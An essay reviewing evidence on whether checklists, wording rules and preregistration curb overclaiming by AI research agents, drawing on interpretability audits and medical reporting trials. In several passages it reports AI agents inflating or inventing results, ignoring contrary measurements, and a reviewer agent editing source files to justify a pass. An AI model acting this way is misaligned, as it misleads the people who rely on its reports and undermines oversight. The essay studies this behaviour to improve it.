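Lin and Liu checked for unstated identification assumptions in ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, probing, activation patching and causal abstraction (which matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model). None had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed some of them in passing, and four did not state any. None included a test that could have counted against an assumption, although three had a partial sensitivity analysis.

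Lin and Liu call the most common pattern *validation-metric substitution*. A paper reports, for example, that a circuit reproduces the model's output, and treats this as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. Five of the ten papers did this fully and three partly. The other two, which kept the validation score separate from the assumptions, were both about how such methods fail.

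That a paper lacks a dedicated section is weak evidence of overclaiming, since no convention required one. Lin and Liu also chose the ten papers to support their position, and a single coder judged them. They acknowledge both limits and do not present the audit as an estimate of how common overclaiming is.

In a larger audit of 30 papers, two human coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts don't normally include a section on assumptions, so finding none in all 30 adds almost no evidence. The count of substitutions is more informative, but it ranged from 19 of 30 when the coders' disagreements were resolved in the papers' favour to 26 when they were resolved against them. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions.

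In the larger audit, under the lenient count, all six SAE papers substituted a metric for the assumptions, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to published work on patching illusions, such as Makelov and colleagues'. If they are right, authors become more careful once a particular pitfall is well known, even without a formal rule, but seven abstracts are too few to establish this.

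### Rerunning the research of agents

Both audits relied on the papers' own descriptions of their experiments. That is riskier with agents, some of which have reported ablations they never ran. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer that reads the code and reruns the experiments.

They gave it 30 interpretability projects. In ten, a research agent had tried to replicate a known result after being given the hypothesis in its instructions. In another ten, an agent had worked on an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers. Each agent project came with a plan, code, data, a code walkthrough and a report. For the human projects, the team extracted the plans from the papers.

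MechEvalAgent works through a checklist of pass-or-fail items in three areas:

- *Coherence*: whether the code follows the plan, the conclusions match the recorded results, the choices have a justification, the effects are large enough to matter and the report includes a measure of uncertainty.
- *Reproducibility*: whether the code runs, and whether a fresh agent that cannot see the report gets the same results from the plan and the code. A separate agent compares the two sets of results, with a tolerance of 5%.
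- *Generalisability*: whether the finding holds in at least one example on another model or on new data.

Eighty percent of the projects had at least one coherence failure, and more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Both figures sound worse than they are, because the team ran each evaluation three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, and a project failed an area if it failed a single item. Many of the reproducibility failures were ordinary programming problems, such as missing packages, arrays of the wrong shape and duplicated code.

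The separate coherence items are a much better measure of how often the projects overclaimed. The last row of the table is inferred from the average failure rate of 27.3% across the five items.

| Coherence item | Projects that failed it |
|---|---|
| No error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests | 24 of 30 |
| Design choices or conclusions without sufficient justification | 7 of 30 |
| Code that does not follow the plan | 7 of 30 |
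| Effects too small to support the conclusion | 2 of 30 |
| Conclusions that do not match the recorded results | 1 of 30 |

The 24 projects in the first row are exactly 80% of the total, so every project with a coherence failure failed to report uncertainty. Omitting it is a fault, but a report without error bars may still describe its evidence correctly. One project seems to have failed the item closest to outright overclaiming.

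In that project, the agent tried to replicate the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent tested the circuit as a good rule about method would require, and found that it retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, which means that on its own the circuit slightly favoured the wrong one. The agent ignored this and wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating a published conclusion it remembered from training.

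A similar problem arose in a project on how a model recognises unanswerable questions. Ablating the agent's circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important. Readers could not have found other problems from the reports alone. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the undisclosed choice made the result look worse. Another agent presented a neuron's support value of +0.13 as an average over the whole task, but it came from a single translation task. A human expert caught this error, which MechEvalAgent missed.

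Overall pass rates were similar for agents (75.0% of items for the replications and 75.7% for the open questions) and humans (78.9% for their repositories). The comparison is rough because the human projects were larger, already published, and exempt from the items on following instructions. The only large difference was in reporting uncertainty, where all 20 agent projects failed, compared with four of the ten human projects. Disclosure checklists explicitly cover this kind of omission, so it is a natural first target for a rule.

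Bai and colleagues also tested how well a reviewer does with less access. The full system agreed with human experts on more than 80% of items. Two reduced versions, one that saw only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it, averaged about 45% agreement with the experts. This was mainly because they failed too many projects when they couldn't check the work, which made them no use for telling good claims from bad ones. Part of the gap was unavoidable, since the experts had also run the code and some items can't be judged without running it. Even so, the result suggests that measuring an agent's overclaiming from its reports alone may be unreliable.

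The experts are not a perfect standard either. They were three of the authors, and only one of them reviewed each project, for an average of 2.2 hours. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It was also biased against negative verdicts, and in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. No item on its checklist deals specifically with associations reported as causes, so even a perfect reviewer using it could not have counted correlational overreach.

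### Choosing a feature without steering it

The Portuguese feature used as an example so far has a real counterpart in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026). In that study, ten agents searched an SAE with 131,072 features for the one that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese, cats or job postings. Each agent attempted 20 tasks three times each, all on Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

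During the search the agents had one experimental tool. They could submit up to 64 texts of their own at a time and see which features were most active, or how active particular candidates were. After an agent had chosen a feature, the benchmark compared it with one that experts had selected. One score measures selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2A - 1)$$

where $A$ is the probability that the feature is more active on a randomly chosen text with the concept than on a randomly chosen control text. A score of 100 means perfect separation, and 0 means no better than chance. Another score measures steering. A language model rates how strongly the concept appears in Gemma's answers when the feature is added, and the score is the improvement over normal answers or over steering in a random direction, whichever is higher.

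The best agent on selectivity, Kimi K3, scored 92.91, close to the experts' 98.92. The best on steering, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47, far below the experts' 57.75. The agents had no way to steer the model during the search, so their lower steering scores don't show that they were careless about causal evidence. The experts also had an advantage because they had used the evaluation texts when choosing most of their features and took their cat feature from a public steering preset.

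The gap in the scores is more useful as a measure of how well observational evidence predicts a causal effect, which varies a lot between tasks. For real estate listings, two features both separated the texts perfectly, so no one could have told them apart from their activations alone, but the experts' choice scored 39 on steering and the other scored 94. Steering with the higher-scoring feature also made more than half of Gemma's answers broken or repetitive.

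In one set of runs on the Portuguese task, however, the two kinds of evidence agreed. The last two selectivity scores in this table are calculated from the published activations.

| Feature chosen by | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (same feature as the experts) | 100 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna | about 46 | 0 |
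| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 40 | 0 |

The features that distinguished Portuguese from its controls also made the model write Portuguese. The other features had no effect, but they were not selective, so they are not examples of Tan and colleagues' point that selective features often fail to steer a model.

In at least one case the agent had the evidence to see this. Claude Opus 5 designed a good test, writing the same short text about a trip to the bakery in three languages. Its candidate feature had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. The feature responded more to English than to Portuguese, so it was not a Portuguese feature, but the agent submitted it anyway. On another task, GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It tested its candidate on the history of a patient with no symptoms, got a strong activation of 70.25,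 and called this negligible in its report. The feature was probably responding to the format of medical notes.

The same Opus 5 did much better when looking for a cat feature. One candidate was strongly active on a sentence about a cat (32.92), but the agent also tested it on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54). It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose the experts' feature instead. Tan and colleagues write that agents frequently misread their measurements. The cases show that this happens even when an agent has designed the right control, but not how often.

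More testing also did not reliably lead to better choices. Opus 5 tested an average of 80 candidates per task, and Sonnet 5 tested 14. In 27 of its 60 attempts, Opus 5 tested the experts' feature and then chose a different one, while Sonnet 5 often saw that feature in a list and never tested it. The two models chose the experts' feature about equally often (25 and 24 times), and their overall scores were almost the same. A rule requiring more tests would not have fixed the misreadings, which came after the tests.

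### Overstated successes and overstated failures

Two wider studies of AI research seem to reach different conclusions about whether agents exaggerate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Both agents overstated these results in their write-ups.

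In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. But when Kirgis's team read the logs and code, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. One ran a fair comparison with a rival method and reported that it overturned the agent's own headline result. Before the study, 7 of the 11 collaborators the team surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick or to keep analysing until something looked significant.

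Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

At least one of these agents still overclaimed. It was trying to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. It tried six statistics from the model's internals, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". This negative overclaim didn't count as misconduct under Kirgis's definition, which covers only attractive results that the evidence does not support. For safety, negative overclaims can be more dangerous than positive ones. An agent that reported "no deception circuit" after searching only part of a model would be making the same error.

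An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper had warned the agent that six failed statistics do not establish a general negative. More generally, when AI reviewers criticised the soundness of the experiments, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but seldom designed a better experiment. One of the human reviewers found the resulting paper so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

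The studies differ in too many ways to explain the contrast with confidence, but the choice of model is probably not the only cause. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose write-ups were inflated in Epoch AI's study. This time it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Epoch AI had set a target that the agents could only reach or miss, which may have made them more likely to claim success. The agents in the Kirgis study had to produce a paper and could not abstain, but they could finish by reporting a negative result. They also faced repeated critical reviews, but no agent did the same project without them, so we can't tell whether the reviews made the agents more honest. With two research questions and a handful of runs, chance could also explain much of the contrast.

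### Why base rates cannot settle whether rules work

None of these studies gave the same agents the same tasks with and without a rule, so none can show what a rule changes. In the MechEvalAgent study, for example, the human repositories reported uncertainty more often than the agents did. Conference checklists are one possible reason, but there are many others, including that the repositories came from published work by experienced researchers. The audits also did not count the sound claims that authors could have made but left out, so they cannot detect claim suppression.

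The audits help with planning a proper trial. In the Joshi pilot, changing one annotator's procedure moved the gap rate by almost 12 points, as large as the effect one might hope for from a rule. A trial should therefore have one annotator, using one fixed prompt, code the reports from both conditions without knowing which condition each report came from.

The pilot also gives an idea of the necessary size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

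$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent claims. For a drop from 50% to 40%, that is 384. Claims from the same report are not independent, and the width of the interval in the pilot suggests multiplying by about 1.75. At 3.7 claims per report, as in the pilot, each condition would need roughly 180 reports. If the rule halved the rate to 25%, about 26 would be enough. The annotation is cheap, since classifying the pilot's claims with eight models cost about $139 in total. Checking whether the claims are *true* costs far more, because someone has to rerun the experiments or build tasks with known answers.

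## Trials of checklists and wording rules in human science

Randomised comparisons, which the audits lack, exist for human authors. Medical journals have been testing written rules on submitting authors since at least 2007. Most of these rules are *reporting guidelines*, lists of what authors must report about how they did a study. The best known, CONSORT (1996), covers clinical trials that assign patients to treatments at random. Authors who follow it state, among other things, how they generated the random sequence, who knew which patient was getting which treatment, and how many patients dropped out. ARRIVE (2010) covers experiments on live animals.

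A disclosure checklist in an agent's prompt works on the same principle. The seven items that Joshi and colleagues propose for interpretability papers would be familiar to anyone who has filled in a CONSORT form.

A checklist has more scope to change an AI agent's experiments than a biologist's. A biologist usually sees the checklist after finishing the experiments, when it is too late to hide which animals got the drug from the person measuring them. An agent can read its checklist before the first experiment, and it can often rerun an experiment in minutes.

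A rule could improve a study's *reporting* (the authors state whether the people measuring the outcome were blind to the treatment), its *conduct* (those people were in fact blind) or its *conclusions* (the claims are no stronger than the evidence). Authors who write "We did not blind anyone" have fully reported on blinding, but this improves neither the study's conduct nor its conclusions. Nearly all the trials measured only reporting.

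### A checklist that the journal requested

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of a trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*, known as IICARus. From March to June 2015, the journal randomly assigned 1,689 newly submitted manuscripts on live animals to either its usual process or the same process plus a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal eventually accepted 672 manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. Trained assessors then scored the accepted papers on 108 questions covering ARRIVE's 38 subitems, without knowing which group each paper came from.

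No paper in either group complied with all 38. The median paper complied with 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the subitem on animal husbandry (food, lighting, temperature and so on) showed a significant improvement. Adequate descriptions of it appeared in 52.1% of the control papers and 74.1% of the checklist papers.

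The journal's email requesting the checklist presented it as mandatory, but in practice it was advisory. The email told authors that they had to complete the checklist before their manuscript could go any further, and that they should give the page on which they dealt with each item. If no checklist arrived, the journal asked once more and then passed the manuscript on anyway. Nobody ever compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

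Only 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had no checklist, and excluding them made little difference to the results. Noncompliance therefore doesn't explain why the papers in this group were much like those outside it.

The trial's main outcome, full compliance with every subitem, was so severe that it could hardly have registered a success. Suppose that authors had a 95% chance of satisfying each subitem, independently of the rest. Their chance of satisfying all of them would still be only

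$$0.95^{38} \approx 0.14$$

and the real papers were nowhere near 95%. One subitem, on the animals' characteristics and health before the experiment, defeated all but one of the 671 papers to which it applied. Unless the checklist fixed that particular omission, at most two of the 672 papers could have complied fully, however much the other 37 subitems improved.

The separate subitems are a fairer measure of the checklist's effect. In the published figures, 29 of the 38 are higher in the checklist group and six are lower, with an average gain of about 2.5 percentage points. Subitems from the same paper tend to be correlated, so this is not strong evidence, but it looks more like a small general improvement than no improvement. The share of papers that explained their sample size rose from 3.5% to 7.5%. The share that stated whether animals were assigned at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%,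 in an unplanned analysis. Reporting of blinding hardly changed (18.8% against 19.2%).

Authors probably report husbandry more readily than blinding because they know what they fed their animals, can add it in a minute and have nothing to lose, whereas admitting that nobody was blinded invites criticism. If agents behave similarly, developers can expect a checklist to produce reliable entries for the model's name and the number of prompts well before it produces a frank list of alternative explanations that the agent did not rule out.

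Recommending ARRIVE in a journal's instructions to authors seems to achieve even less. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues, 2018) compared five journals that recommended ARRIVE with two that did not. In 2015, papers in the recommending journals fully reported 60.5% of ARRIVE's items, and papers in the others 60.2%. IICARus scored papers differently, so the higher percentages here are little evidence of better reporting. Both groups had improved since 2009, before ARRIVE existed, and the journals that did not mention it had improved slightly more. This is weak evidence because the study covered only seven journals and was not randomised, but it agrees with IICARus.

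### A checklist with editors behind it

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Nature journals. From May 2013, they required life sciences authors to complete a checklist while revising a paper and show where the paper addressed each point. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019), in *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research*, compared papers submitted before and after the change. For each paper, the group looked for one on a similar topic, published at about the same time by another publisher. Assessors worked from copies without dates or journal names.

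The main outcome was again all-or-nothing, but it had only four parts: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculations and excluded animals. In the Nature journals, the number of animal studies that covered all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the matched papers, it went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189.

Authors could comply by stating that they had *not* taken a precaution, and most of those who complied did so. The table separates these statements from reports that a precaution was taken. Its last column combines the published counts.

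| Precaution in animal studies, Nature journals | Authors reported taking it, before and after | Authors addressed it at all, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation, with the method | 1.8% → 11.2% | 10% → 68% |
| Blinding | 4.0% → 22.8% | 6% → 63% |
| Sample size calculation | 2.0% → 14.8% | 4% → 64% |

The last column measures reporting, which improved greatly. The middle column comes closer to measuring conduct, but it overstates any change in conduct because a laboratory that had always blinded its assessors without saying so would count as an improvement once it reported the blinding. Authors also first saw the checklist at the revision stage, after they had done most of their experiments.

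Statistics are a better place to look for changes in conduct, because authors can redo an analysis without new animals. The share of animal studies whose authors reported checking the assumptions behind their tests rose from 9% to 27%. The share whose authors reported correcting for multiple comparisons went from 54% to 57%, which is no clear change. The checklist may have prompted some extra work, though here too authors may have mentioned checks they had always done.

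The NPQIP group thinks that admitting a lack of blinding is still progress, and for readers it is, because they can discount a result if they know the assessors weren't blinded. An agent's note that it never tested Spanish helps readers in the same way.

The checklist may not have caused the improvement, because the study was not randomised and editors and reviewers at the Nature journals probably started paying more attention to these matters at about the same time. The matched papers also came mostly from less selective journals, with *PLOS ONE* supplying the most. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compares *Nature* with a closer rival, *Cell*, and also links the checklist to better reporting, though not of the animals' sex. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* applies an automated score to far more papers than people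 could read. *Nature*'s average score rose by nearly two points over a few years around the time it adopted the checklist. At *PNAS*, which had mostly just called for more rigour in several published reports, the average rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

Hair and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own trial to the effort put into implementing the checklist. *Nature* introduced it across the organisation with a lot of editorial involvement, whereas *PLOS ONE* sent an email. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the *Nature* study also had a shorter list of precautions to meet, and authors who are close to publishing in *Nature* have a strong incentive to do what an editor asks.

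The evidence for CONSORT has the same weakness on a larger scale. In a review for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, Turner and colleagues (2012) gathered 50 evaluations, most of which compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. The endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. The largest difference was in whether authors explained how they had kept the next treatment assignment hidden from the person enrolling patients. In endorsing journals 45% of trials included this explanation, against 22% elsewhere. Journals that endorse CONSORT may well have better editors and more experienced authors, which would improve reporting even without the guideline. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research* describes a similar review of nine other guidelines,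 which was inconclusive.

### Who compares the list with the paper

If effort is what matters, researchers should be able to show it in a randomised trial by giving the same list to different people. Several teams have run trials roughly like this.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials with ordinary peer reviewers. In one, across seven journals, reviewers of clinical trials received an extra email that listed the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items and asked them to check each one and request anything missing from the authors. The other, at *BMJ Open*, took the same approach with papers describing plans for clinical trials. The short list addressed one obvious complaint about ARRIVE, its length.

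Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, assigned someone solely to apply the checklist, also at *BMJ Open*. A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well took the checklist submitted by the authors, looked for eight core items in the manuscript, and noted what was missing. The authors then received specific requests with an example of a good answer. One request, for instance, was to specify exactly who was blinded, because the term "double-blind" did not make that clear.

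Other teams gave the checklist to the writers. In the trial of a writing tool called COBWEB (2015), 41 public health students each wrote up the methods of a real clinical trial from its protocol in a four-hour session. For a random half of the sections, they could use the tool, which showed the relevant CONSORT items with examples. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tested a similar aid in researchers' ordinary work. They sent researchers who were starting to write up a study either a template with the guideline's items built in or a recommendation of which guideline to use.

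| Who used the list | Papers analysed | Completeness with it | Completeness without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewers, 10 CONSORT items (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Peer reviewers, 10 items on trial plans (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| A CONSORT specialist (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 7.0 of 8 items | 5.7 of 8 items |
| Students writing in a supervised session (COBWEB) | 41 | 7.1 out of 10 | 5.0 out of 10 |
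| Researchers writing on their own (Struthers and colleagues) | 37 | 57% | 50% |

All of these are measures of reporting. Reminding reviewers had almost no effect, and the trials were large enough to make a big benefit unlikely, since the upper ends of their 95% intervals were gains of 8 and 6 percentage points. Speich and colleagues suggest that busy, unpaid reviewers won't take on another task, and that they may not know the guidelines any better than authors do. It is also possible that reviewers asked for better reporting and authors didn't act on the requests.

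The specialist's requests worked much better. Of nine papers that came back revised, six reached the maximum score and two more improved. In the control group, the only revised paper with a maximum score had started with it. With only 24 manuscripts, the scoring of the six that editors rejected could affect the result, and the method was peculiar. A rejected manuscript that had started with $b$ items out of 8 received a final score of $8 - b$, so worse manuscripts scored higher, because the team counted rejecting a badly reported trial as an editorial success. The result doesn't depend on this scoring. Among the 18 revised papers alone, the adjusted difference was 1.75 items, larger than the 1.43 in the main analysis.

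A more serious limit is that the specialist asked for the same eight items that the assessors later scored. The trial shows that authors will supply a missing detail when someone points it out, but not that they became more careful about anything else. The process also took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. The checker may not need to be an expert, though. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test in which junior researchers, after training and with a CONSORT-based tool, spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did.

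The results for writers depend a good deal on the setting. COBWEB's students had a protocol, a few hours to work through it and nothing else to do. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* tested a related tool, offered to authors at 46 journals after submission, and found no detectable difference. Struthers and colleagues offered their template earlier, but of the 130 researchers they randomised, only 37 returned manuscripts. The interval around their 7-point difference runs from about −5 to +18, so the template could be useless or very useful.

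An agent resembles COBWEB's students more than a busy professor, because it gets the list just before it writes, can't put the email aside for later, and always hands in the report. The null results that came from people not opening the attachment are therefore poor predictors for agents. The specialist's success is more relevant because it came from comparing particular answers with a particular text, a job the developer can give to a separate program or model.

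### One result, three descriptions

Two earlier trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* tested additions to peer review. In the first, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues found that adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the final manuscripts, while suggesting guidelines to the ordinary reviewers had no significant effect. In the second, in 2011, Cobo's team randomised 92 papers to conventional review, either alone or with an additional review that checked for missing guideline items. Papers assigned the additional review scored 0.25 points higher on a five-point quality scale (95% interval −0.05 to 0.54). The difference was 0.33 points, and significant, when the team grouped papers by the review they had actually received.

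The extra review probably helped a bit, but it is hard to say more than that. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools the checklist comparisons from both trials (152 manuscripts in total) and estimates a small effect, with an interval that again includes zero.

Later writers have described the 2011 result differently. Blanco and colleagues call it "slightly positive" and smaller than the team had hoped. The European Association of Science Editors, in its summary *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), reports a "moderate improvement". Speich and colleagues cite it alongside Blanco's trial as evidence of a "strong improvement". All of these writers specialize in accurate reporting, and Speich's team followed CONSORT in writing their paper. But CONSORT governs how authors describe their own trial and has little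 influence on how they describe someone else's. An agent's report likewise contains many sentences that a checklist about its own experiments would not cover.

The EASE summary also concludes that authors should know the requirements from the beginning of a study, because they struggled to meet high methodological standards so late in the research. Struthers and colleagues describe a small pilot consistent with this, in which 20 authors completed a checklist just before submission and only five then added anything to their methods sections.

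### Checklists that did not match their papers

A completed checklist can reassure an editor even if it is inaccurate. Some journals publish the checklists that authors submit, so readers can compare them with the papers. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison for 12 randomly chosen clinical trials.

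Six of the 12 sets of authors had used the wrong checklist. They had filled in the standard CONSORT form, but their designs needed one of its extensions, such as the one for trials that randomise whole clinics instead of patients. Of the other six, one had a checklist that matched the paper on all six items the team examined. In one of the mismatches, the authors had ticked the item about keeping treatment assignments hidden, but they wrote in the paper that they made a card for each possible sequence and picked one blindly for each participant. That doesn't explain how they kept the assignment concealed or how anyone could repeat the procedure.

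The researchers probably thought that picking a card answered the question, so this doesn't look like lying. Blanco and colleagues also blame the form, since the item on blinding begins "If done", which encourages researchers to skip it if their trial was unblinded. A checklist for agents can avoid this problem by using "State whether you ran an intervention" instead of "If you ran an intervention, describe it", which lets an agent that ran none leave the field empty.

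Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, found further mismatches between claimed and actual compliance. They examined 250 animal studies from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. In 18, the authors claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none came close to full compliance. Three included a checklist, but the authors had left out important information, such as the animals' health, or marked it as "not relevant". The team conclude that submitting a checklist will not improve full compliance, but three checklists are weak evidence for that.

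IICARus provides indirect evidence from many more papers. Of the accepted papers, 301 came with a completed checklist on which the authors were supposed to give a page number for each item. Assessors found an adequate explanation of the sample size in 23 of these papers and a statement of all the relevant baseline facts about the animals in none. Hair and colleagues did not examine the checklists, so some authors may have honestly left those lines blank. If they did, the journal had hundreds of checklists that disclosed missing information and did not act on any of them.

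Part of the mismatch comes from the items themselves and would remain even if authors were perfectly conscientious. The IICARus assessors had to pass a test before starting, yet they still disagreed about some questions. Their agreement was excellent on whether the title named the species, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa was only −0.03 on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. In the Nature study, two trained assessors agreed only half the time on whether the groups in a comparison had similar variance. If assessors can't agree on whether a paper satisfies a rule, its authors can't reliably know either, and no one can enforce the rule fairly. Language models' disagreement about the rung of a claim's wording is the same kind of problem. Both Hair's team and the NPQIP group recommend measuring agreement while developing a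 checklist, and rewriting or dropping items with poor agreement.

### Rules about what authors conclude

A paper can satisfy every item discussed so far and still draw a conclusion that goes far beyond its results. Medical researchers call this *spin*, which means presenting findings as more favourable or better supported than they are. *A randomized trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin* (Ghannad, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule against it and is the closest human parallel to telling an agent not to overclaim.

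Researchers randomised 184 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. Authors in the intervention group received short instructions about their abstract's conclusion along with the reviewers' comments. Editors invited revisions of 108 papers, 54 in each group. Assessors who did not know which group each paper was in then read the revised conclusions, and found spin in 31 papers with instructions (57%) and 34 without (63%).

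This trial measured whether conclusions matched the evidence, which is what matters for overclaiming. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 24 percentage points less spin to 13 points more. By the sample size formula used above for a trial with agents, 54 papers per group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 63% to about 37%, and not much chance of detecting anything smaller. So it is very unlikely that the rule removed nearly all the spin, but the trial could have missed a reduction of a quarter.

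The authors who got the instructions changed the wording of the conclusion in 34 papers, compared with 26 in the control group. But only 23 papers in the intervention group ended up free of spin, so at least 11 of the reworded conclusions still contained it. Anyone who judged the effect of such an instruction on an agent by counting edits would mistake a result like this for a success.

A rule about particular verbs is easier to follow and to check. Many medical journals already have one for observational studies, which follow people without assigning them to a treatment. Under this rule, a paper should say that coffee "is associated with" longer life, not that it "extends" life. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined how such language is used in 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals. Three reviewers read each article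 and rated how strongly the sentence linking the exposure to the outcome implied a cause. They separately rated what any recommendation for action implied about cause. Advice to drink more coffee, for instance, makes sense only if coffee extends life.

In the abstracts, the linking sentence had no causal implication in 13.8% of cases, a weak one in 34.2%, a moderate one in 33.2% and a strong one in 18.7%. The recommendations implied a stronger causal claim than the linking sentence in 44.5% of the articles, and about the same in another 40.3%. Cautious verbs and causal advice often appeared together, so the wording of a finding was a poor guide to what the authors wanted readers to do about it. Haber and colleagues rated the language and did not judge whether the advice was wrong. A doctor may have good reasons from other studies to act on an association.

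"Associate", the approved verb, was the most common linking word, appearing in 45.7% of the abstracts, but more than half of the reviewers thought that even "association" implied causation at least to some extent. Readers seem to have learned that researchers use it when they mean "cause" but aren't allowed to say so.

This is a problem for any rule that only matches verbs to methods. An agent that has only recorded activations could write "F is active on Portuguese sentences in this sample", which has a claim gap of zero, and then recommend switching F off to stop the model from slipping into Portuguese. The recommendation presupposes an effect that the agent never tested, and it is the sentence an engineer is most likely to act on. A wording rule for agents should therefore treat a recommendation as a claim on the rung that the proposed action requires. Recommending "switch F off" requires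 rung 2, so the agent would have to ablate F first.

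## Preregistration in human science and its limits for agents

Most authors encounter a checklist or a wording rule after they have their results. By then they may have measured ten outcomes and reported only the best one, and careful wording will not disclose the other nine. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers commit to their analyses in advance.

### What a plan fixed in advance prevents

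The main target is *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant and then reporting only that one. Suppose that no effect exists and that each analysis has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ independent analyses is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

or 40% for ten analyses and 64% for 20. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figures are lower, but they can still be far above 5%. An agent that wants to show that ablating the Portuguese feature F harms Portuguese more than Spanish has plenty to vary. It can change the sentences, set F to zero or to its average value, and drop prompts that gave odd output.

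A related practice is *HARKing* (hypothesising after the results are known), in which a researcher finds a pattern in the data and presents it as if they had predicted it.

Preregistration works like this:

1. The researcher writes down the hypothesis, the sample, the measurements, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test.
2. A public registry stores a read-only copy with a date.
3. The researcher collects the data and runs the planned analyses.
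4. The paper reports all of them, discloses any change from the plan and labels everything else as exploratory.
5. Someone compares the paper with the plan.

The last step often doesn't happen. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) points out that few readers will take the time for it, and most will assume that the researchers did what they had planned.

How much researchers commit to also varies a lot. A registration can be a single sentence. A detailed analysis plan, which economists call a *pre-analysis plan*, leaves as few choices open as possible. In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results.

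| Record | What it might fix for F | Who reviews it beforehand | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief registration | "Ablating F will harm Portuguese more than Spanish." | Usually nobody | The sentences, the kind of ablation, the measure of harm, the exclusions |
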